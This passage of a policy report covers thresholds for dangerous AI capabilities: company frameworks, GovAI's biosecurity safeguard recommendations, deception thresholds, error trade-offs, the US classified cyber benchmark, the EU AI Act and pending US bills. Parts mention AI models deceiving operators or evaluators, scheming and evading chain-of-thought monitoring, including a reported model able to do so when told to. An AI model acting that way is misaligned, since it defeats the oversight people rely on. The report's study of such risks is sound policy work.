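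The consequences of crossing a threshold matter as much as its wording. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a "High" model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. Until its policy changed in February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace. That argument is also a reason for governments to set thresholds, because they can bind competitors too.

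### Acting when nobody can rule a threshold out

Companies have added safeguards without concluding that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI says it has treated models as above a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had reached it, even without direct evidence. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5 for biology that August.

The practice suits the available tests, which can sometimes rule out danger but cannot prove it. Once models score near the maximum on the easy tests, a company can either act without proof of danger or wait for it, and for biological weapons the clearest proof would be an attack.

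The clearest recent case involves hacking. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its highest threshold. In response, the company tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It still released the model later, as GPT-6 Astra.

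A government that adopted this rule would have to say what size of uplift the evidence must rule out, and with what degree of confidence. The laboratory trial of novices, for example, ruled out a very large uplift on the core tasks but not a moderate one. Without a stated standard, developers and critics could always disagree about whether the evidence was enough.

The rule also takes effect only once per threshold. After a company decides to treat every new flagship model as above the lower threshold, the rule adds no new requirements until it becomes unclear whether a model has reached the upper one. In between, models may become much more capable without any change in what the company has to do.

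### Requirements that tighten as uplift grows

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* addresses that gap. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and the rate at which they block harmless requests.
2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do.
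3. Judge the safeguards for each major way of offering the model, not once per model.
4. Specify how requirements become stricter as uplift increases within a threshold category.
5. Report how the developer reassesses and updates safeguards after new findings.
6. Give vetted researchers access to abilities that the public cannot use.
7. Add other forms of oversight wherever such access relaxes the model's own restrictions.

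The fourth recommendation follows because a model that gives twice the uplift needs safeguards that fail half as often to keep the risk the same. If the requirements are fixed within a category, the risk grows with uplift until the model reaches the next category.

The third recommendation matters because an attacker will look for whichever product protects the same model least.

GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine test results from different layers of protection and show which kinds of attacker a product could withstand. The idea is attractive for regulation because an official could require a level instead of interpreting a dozen scores, but it is still preliminary. GovAI acknowledges that current tests mostly examine safeguards in the model itself and cover access controls and monitoring after release much less. Until tests cover those layers, a combined level would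 depend partly on the developer's own account of them.

### What a threshold for deception would have to specify

A weapons threshold can refer to a kind of attacker and a kind of harm, but a deception threshold has no such obvious reference point. Anyone writing one would first have to specify which behaviour counts, such as false statements to users, hiding what an action does, or evading a monitor. They would also have to specify whether the limit applies to what a model can do or to what it tends to do.

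A limit on a model's tendency to deceive needs a maximum rate and a defined set of situations, because a model's behavior can vary greatly between situations. The limit should also depend on what the model can access, since the same lie matters more from an agent that controls a company's servers than from a chatbot discussing films. Testers would also need a rule for handling runs in which the model suspects it is being tested.

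Verifying a low limit takes many test runs. To be 95% confident that a model deceives in fewer than one in 10,000 situations of a given kind, testers would need about 30,000 independent runs with no deception. That is about 100 times the number of scenarios in the AI Security Institute's largest sabotage test.

No company or government appears to have published a threshold that specifies all this. OpenAI comes closest on ability, with three tiers for "loss of control". In the first, a model deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. In the second, it can reliably evade various detection methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought. In the third, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is escaping human control. GPT-6 Astra could evade chain-of-thought monitoring when told to, so it meets at least part of the second description. OpenAI calls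 these tiers exploratory, except for the part about AI improving itself. The tiers set no limit on how often a model may deceive people.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive systems, and that have at least a moderate capacity for "subterfuge". The developer of such a model should make a strong argument that the model will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Evidence that the model lacks a tendency to deceive is one of several things that could support the argument. This standard accounts for access well but does not specify how much evidence is enough.

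A model that reaches Google DeepMind's tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness" can still qualify for release if the company judges it very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it a significant danger. All three companies thus use a model's abilities to decide when to be concerned, and rely at least partly on evidence about its tendencies when deciding whether that concern has been resolved.

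### False passes and false alarms

Any pass mark will sometimes give the wrong result. A false pass lets a dangerous model through without adequate safeguards, while a false alarm imposes safeguards, delay or a ban on a model that did not need them. Moving the mark reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better test.

How cautious to be depends on the cost of each error. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous enough to need a measure, the measure is worth taking when:

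p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a false pass)

If passing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as failing a safe one, a 1% probability that the model is dangerous is enough to justify failing it. A pandemic could kill millions of people, so for biological weapons the ratio could easily be higher. This is the best argument for acting when tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

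The argument is strongest for measures with few drawbacks. A filter that blocks a narrow set of dangerous requests inconveniences few people, though a cruder one also blocks legitimate science. Banning a release has far greater drawbacks than adding a filter, so a ban needs a higher probability of danger to justify it. The choice is especially hard for open-weight models, because filters can't realistically replace withholding the model, and nobody can recall the weights if it wrongly passes.

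Clymer and colleagues also warn that if evaluators choose a cautious value for every uncertain input, the errors multiply and may lead to repeated alarms over models that turn out to be harmless. Companies and ministers would then learn to ignore the alarms. One remedy is to use best estimates for the inputs, with ranges that reflect the actual uncertainty, and to put the caution in the threshold, where everyone can see it.

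Cheap tests can help with both errors if evaluators use them in the right order. NIST suggests starting with inexpensive tests and moving to more expensive ones when the result is inconclusive or worrying, and the AI Security Institute also tests in tiers. The first test should be strict enough that a dangerous model would almost never pass it. A false alarm then leads only to a second test. But as models improve, nearly all of them need that second test, and Anterola and colleagues could not find such a test for biology.

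## Thresholds governments have adopted

Companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves. The United States and the European Union now have official rules that attach consequences to what a model can do, but they measure different things and disagree about who should set the thresholds.

### The American benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the National Security Agency) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. NIST, the federal standards agency, has only a consulting role.

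The same departments set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA then decides which models have reached it, after consulting CISA and White House officials. The order does not specify a score or describe the tasks.

A developer that takes part can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can work with officials to choose these partners, who receive the model before the public does. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, an earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window.

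The order also states that this part of it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. A high score therefore has little formal effect. Officials may ask for access, but the order does not require the developer to grant it, add a safeguard or wait for the results. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, finds no penalty for companies that don't take part, but predicts that they may be at a disadvantage when they bid for government contracts.

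The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that gave novices substantial help with a pathogen, or that regularly deceived its operators, could score low on it and never become a covered model. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* collects comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Theo Bearman, a researcher there, wanted the definition to also cover CBRN weapons and the automation of AI research.

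No published document seems to have extended the benchmark since then. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described the finished tests in August as cybersecurity assessments. The details are secret, so an unannounced extension is possible. The US testing centre can still examine biological and chemical risks under its own agreements with companies, but no public threshold applies to the results.

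Bearman also doubted that 30 days would be enough, because outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies allowed them. The human trials described earlier took weeks or months, so a test of weapons uplift would be hard to finish in 30 days even if the order covered it.

The process may not cover models that developers keep internal at all. The America First Policy Institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It wants developers to disclose any system, at any stage of development, that matches or exceeds their best existing one on the classified benchmark. The gap matters because one of the models involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face was an unreleased OpenAI model.

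### Restrictions that came before the test

The government restricted two companies' models before the benchmark was due. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which ended public access to them. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the department was letting Anthropic reactivate both.

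Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June. The company said it did this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

The classified benchmark was not due until 1 August, so officials cannot have applied a finished version in June, though they may have used other tests. The heaviest consequences any American developer has faced for a model's abilities were therefore not based on a published pass mark, and perhaps not on any agreed one.

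Commentators of different political leanings concluded that the voluntary scheme was really a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the events of June confirmed what its author had predicted when Trump signed the order. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, infers that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and would have responded to a request with that in mind. Altman's comment gives this some support, since it suggests that the company would have preferred an open launch.

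The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the government acted without explicit authority from Congress, published criteria or a clear way to challenge the decision in court. That objection would hold even if the models were dangerous. Developers can't prepare for a decision with no stated basis as they could for a strict test, provided they knew what the test covered and what failure meant.

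### What the White House has not published

The White House announced at the start of August that its AI framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself, which sets out how companies and officials are to work together, is not classified, but the White House declined to release it.

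OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that most developers of open-source models did not see it. Companies that have read the draft can plan releases around it, while smaller rivals have to guess whether the process applies to their models.

The legal organisation Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that nearly everything of substance was blacked out. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the administration had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

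On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI, the testing centre, to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The centre was to keep testing and sharing results within government. Gizmodo's summary links the instruction to fears that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

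The pause cannot have been complete, because CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between July and September. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research, though NIST still issued draft guidance on methods for uplift studies that month.

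### How much of a test has to be secret

Secrecy keeps test questions out of training data, and it has other benefits. A developer that knows the exact threshold might tune a model to score just below it, and detailed results could show an attacker which model to use and for what.

The concern about attackers is most serious for a new model with an unfixed weakness. It is less serious for an open-weight model that has been out for months, since attackers can run their own tests. Even then, a government's specialists may find something that most attackers would miss.

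These reasons don't justify withholding the whole scheme. Britain keeps the live questions in its driving theory test private but publishes the pass mark, which doesn't help candidates answer the questions. A weapons threshold is more sensitive, because it may reveal which step of an attack officials worry about. But publishing the rules on who takes part, who decides and how a company can appeal would barely help an attacker. The White House has not classified the framework, which makes the refusal to publish it harder to defend on security grounds.

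Secrecy also means mistakes can go uncorrected, because outsiders can't check the answer keys. The NSA helps set the standard for the American benchmark, and the agency's director decides who has met it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch an error.

Critics also worry that secret criteria allow favouritism. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, told Marcus that such criteria are "fertile ground for corruption". No published rule would prevent an administration from quietly giving one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refusing the other's, to use a hypothetical example from the Center for American Progress.

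Secrecy can also hurt defenders, because a business choosing a model can't act on a warning that stays in a classified system. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd, a Republican who supports the administration's security aims, argued that CAISI's findings on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe models and that open results help other researchers improve their own tests.

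### Assessors from outside the deciding agency

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to check the benchmark without publishing it. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The assessors would act as intermediaries between the developers and the agencies, and officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud computing services in a similar way through the FedRAMP programme.

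The centres have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The federation accepts that another layer would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the contracts already exist. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

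The assessors would be independent of AI companies, but they would still have a conflict of interest because the Defense Department sponsors them and the NSA is part of that department. A laboratory might hesitate to tell its main customer that the customer's test is flawed. It could still catch technical errors, which is better than having no outside check. Giving the assessors a second sponsor or a duty to report to Congress would make them more independent.

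Bearman suggests standards for giving qualified third parties access to models, partly because government evaluators may be unable to keep up with the number of releases. This would widen the range of testers but would not by itself let any of them see the classified benchmark.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common approximation is:

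training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are fragments of text about the size of a short word. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a model cannot lower the figure by deliberately underperforming on a test. But compute measures the size of the training run, not danger, and a small model trained on specialist biology data could be more useful to an attacker than a much larger general one. The EU AI Act partly allows for this by letting the European Commission designate models below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, and by letting developers argue that a model above it does not.

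Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one accepted way to meet these duties. Signing is optional, but companies that do not sign, such as Meta, must still comply with the Act by other means.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception among the possible causes. The European rules therefore cover both weapons uplift and deception, which the American benchmark leaves out.

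Each company sets its own risk tiers under the Code. The tiers must be measurable and must refer to a model's abilities, though they can also consider its tendencies or estimated harm. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches its top tier must add a higher one. The company must also allow a safety margin. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must either add safeguards and reassess the model, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

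A company can base its tiers on its existing thresholds, vague wording included, but the AI Office receives the company's framework and can challenge it.

For each of the four risks, companies must use evaluation methods that are at least state-of-the-art. The Code's examples include question sets, red-teaming, human uplift studies, simulations and stand-ins for classified material. Evaluators must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic attackers could, and reduce the chance that the model deceives them during the test. They must also check how well safeguards resist jailbreaks. Independent outside evaluators must also take part, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

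These requirements match much of the best practice described in earlier sections, but they do not require a particular benchmark, a minimum number of participants or a pass mark. Two signatories could run quite different biology tests and both plausibly claim to be at the state of the art. This flexibility keeps the Code usable after models saturate any particular test, but it makes results hard to compare.

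Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release. The public may get only a summary, with sensitive details removed.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a risk, and the Office can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

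Britain has no comparable statutory threshold. Levi and colleagues still see UK AISI's testing as a more institutionalised government role than the American framework.

### What a failed test would mean under American bills

Bills now before Congress will lapse if it doesn't pass them before its current term ends in January 2027. The Congressional Research Service says lawmakers could either keep the voluntary approach or require tests of some models before release.

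The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to mandatory testing for the dangers this report covers. It would set up a Department of Energy testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The programme would estimate the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control, use of a model as a weapon, and scheming by the model. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

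The ban would apply to developers that refuse the test. If a model did badly, the department would give its developer a formal report on the risks but would not ban the model. The department would also use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress. Testing models before setting a pass mark is sensible if nobody yet knows where the mark should be, but for the first year or so a developer could get an alarming report and release the model anyway.

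Other proposals are less relevant or less developed. The Congressional Research Service says the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) would require evaluation before deployment, but the bill deals with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so its evaluation would not measure weapons risks. The service also mentions a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would outline security testing for frontier models. Its summary of the draft does not mention a consequence for failing a test.

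The Center for American Progress describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to settle some of the questions that arose in June. The think tank would let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional power to overrule the decision. A company could then contest a failed test, so someone outside the testing agency would have to see the evidence.

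### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it measures | Who sets the mark | Who sees the mark | What follows from reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Officials, and perhaps developers | A request for up to 30 days' access |
| EU AI Act | Computation used in training | EU legislators | Everyone | Duties to test, reduce and report risks |
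| EU Code of Practice | CBRN, loss of control, hacking, manipulation | Each company | AI Office; the public may see a summary | More safeguards, or no release |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Likelihood of serious incidents | Nobody yet | No mark to see | A report to the developer |

No government sets its own threshold for weapons uplift or deception in these rules. The American government has set one for hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack on a simulated network worked. The EU asks companies to write their own thresholds for weapons and loss of control. This division reflects the state of the tests, since researchers who looked for a shared minimum found one for hacking but not for biology.

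A developer that sells in both the EU and the US may also face conflicting rules. The EU can demand access to a model and fine a company that withholds it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that nobody outside the process knows whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the EU could fine a company for keeping to its agreement with the US government, and UK AISI could lose the early access that its tests of American models depend on.
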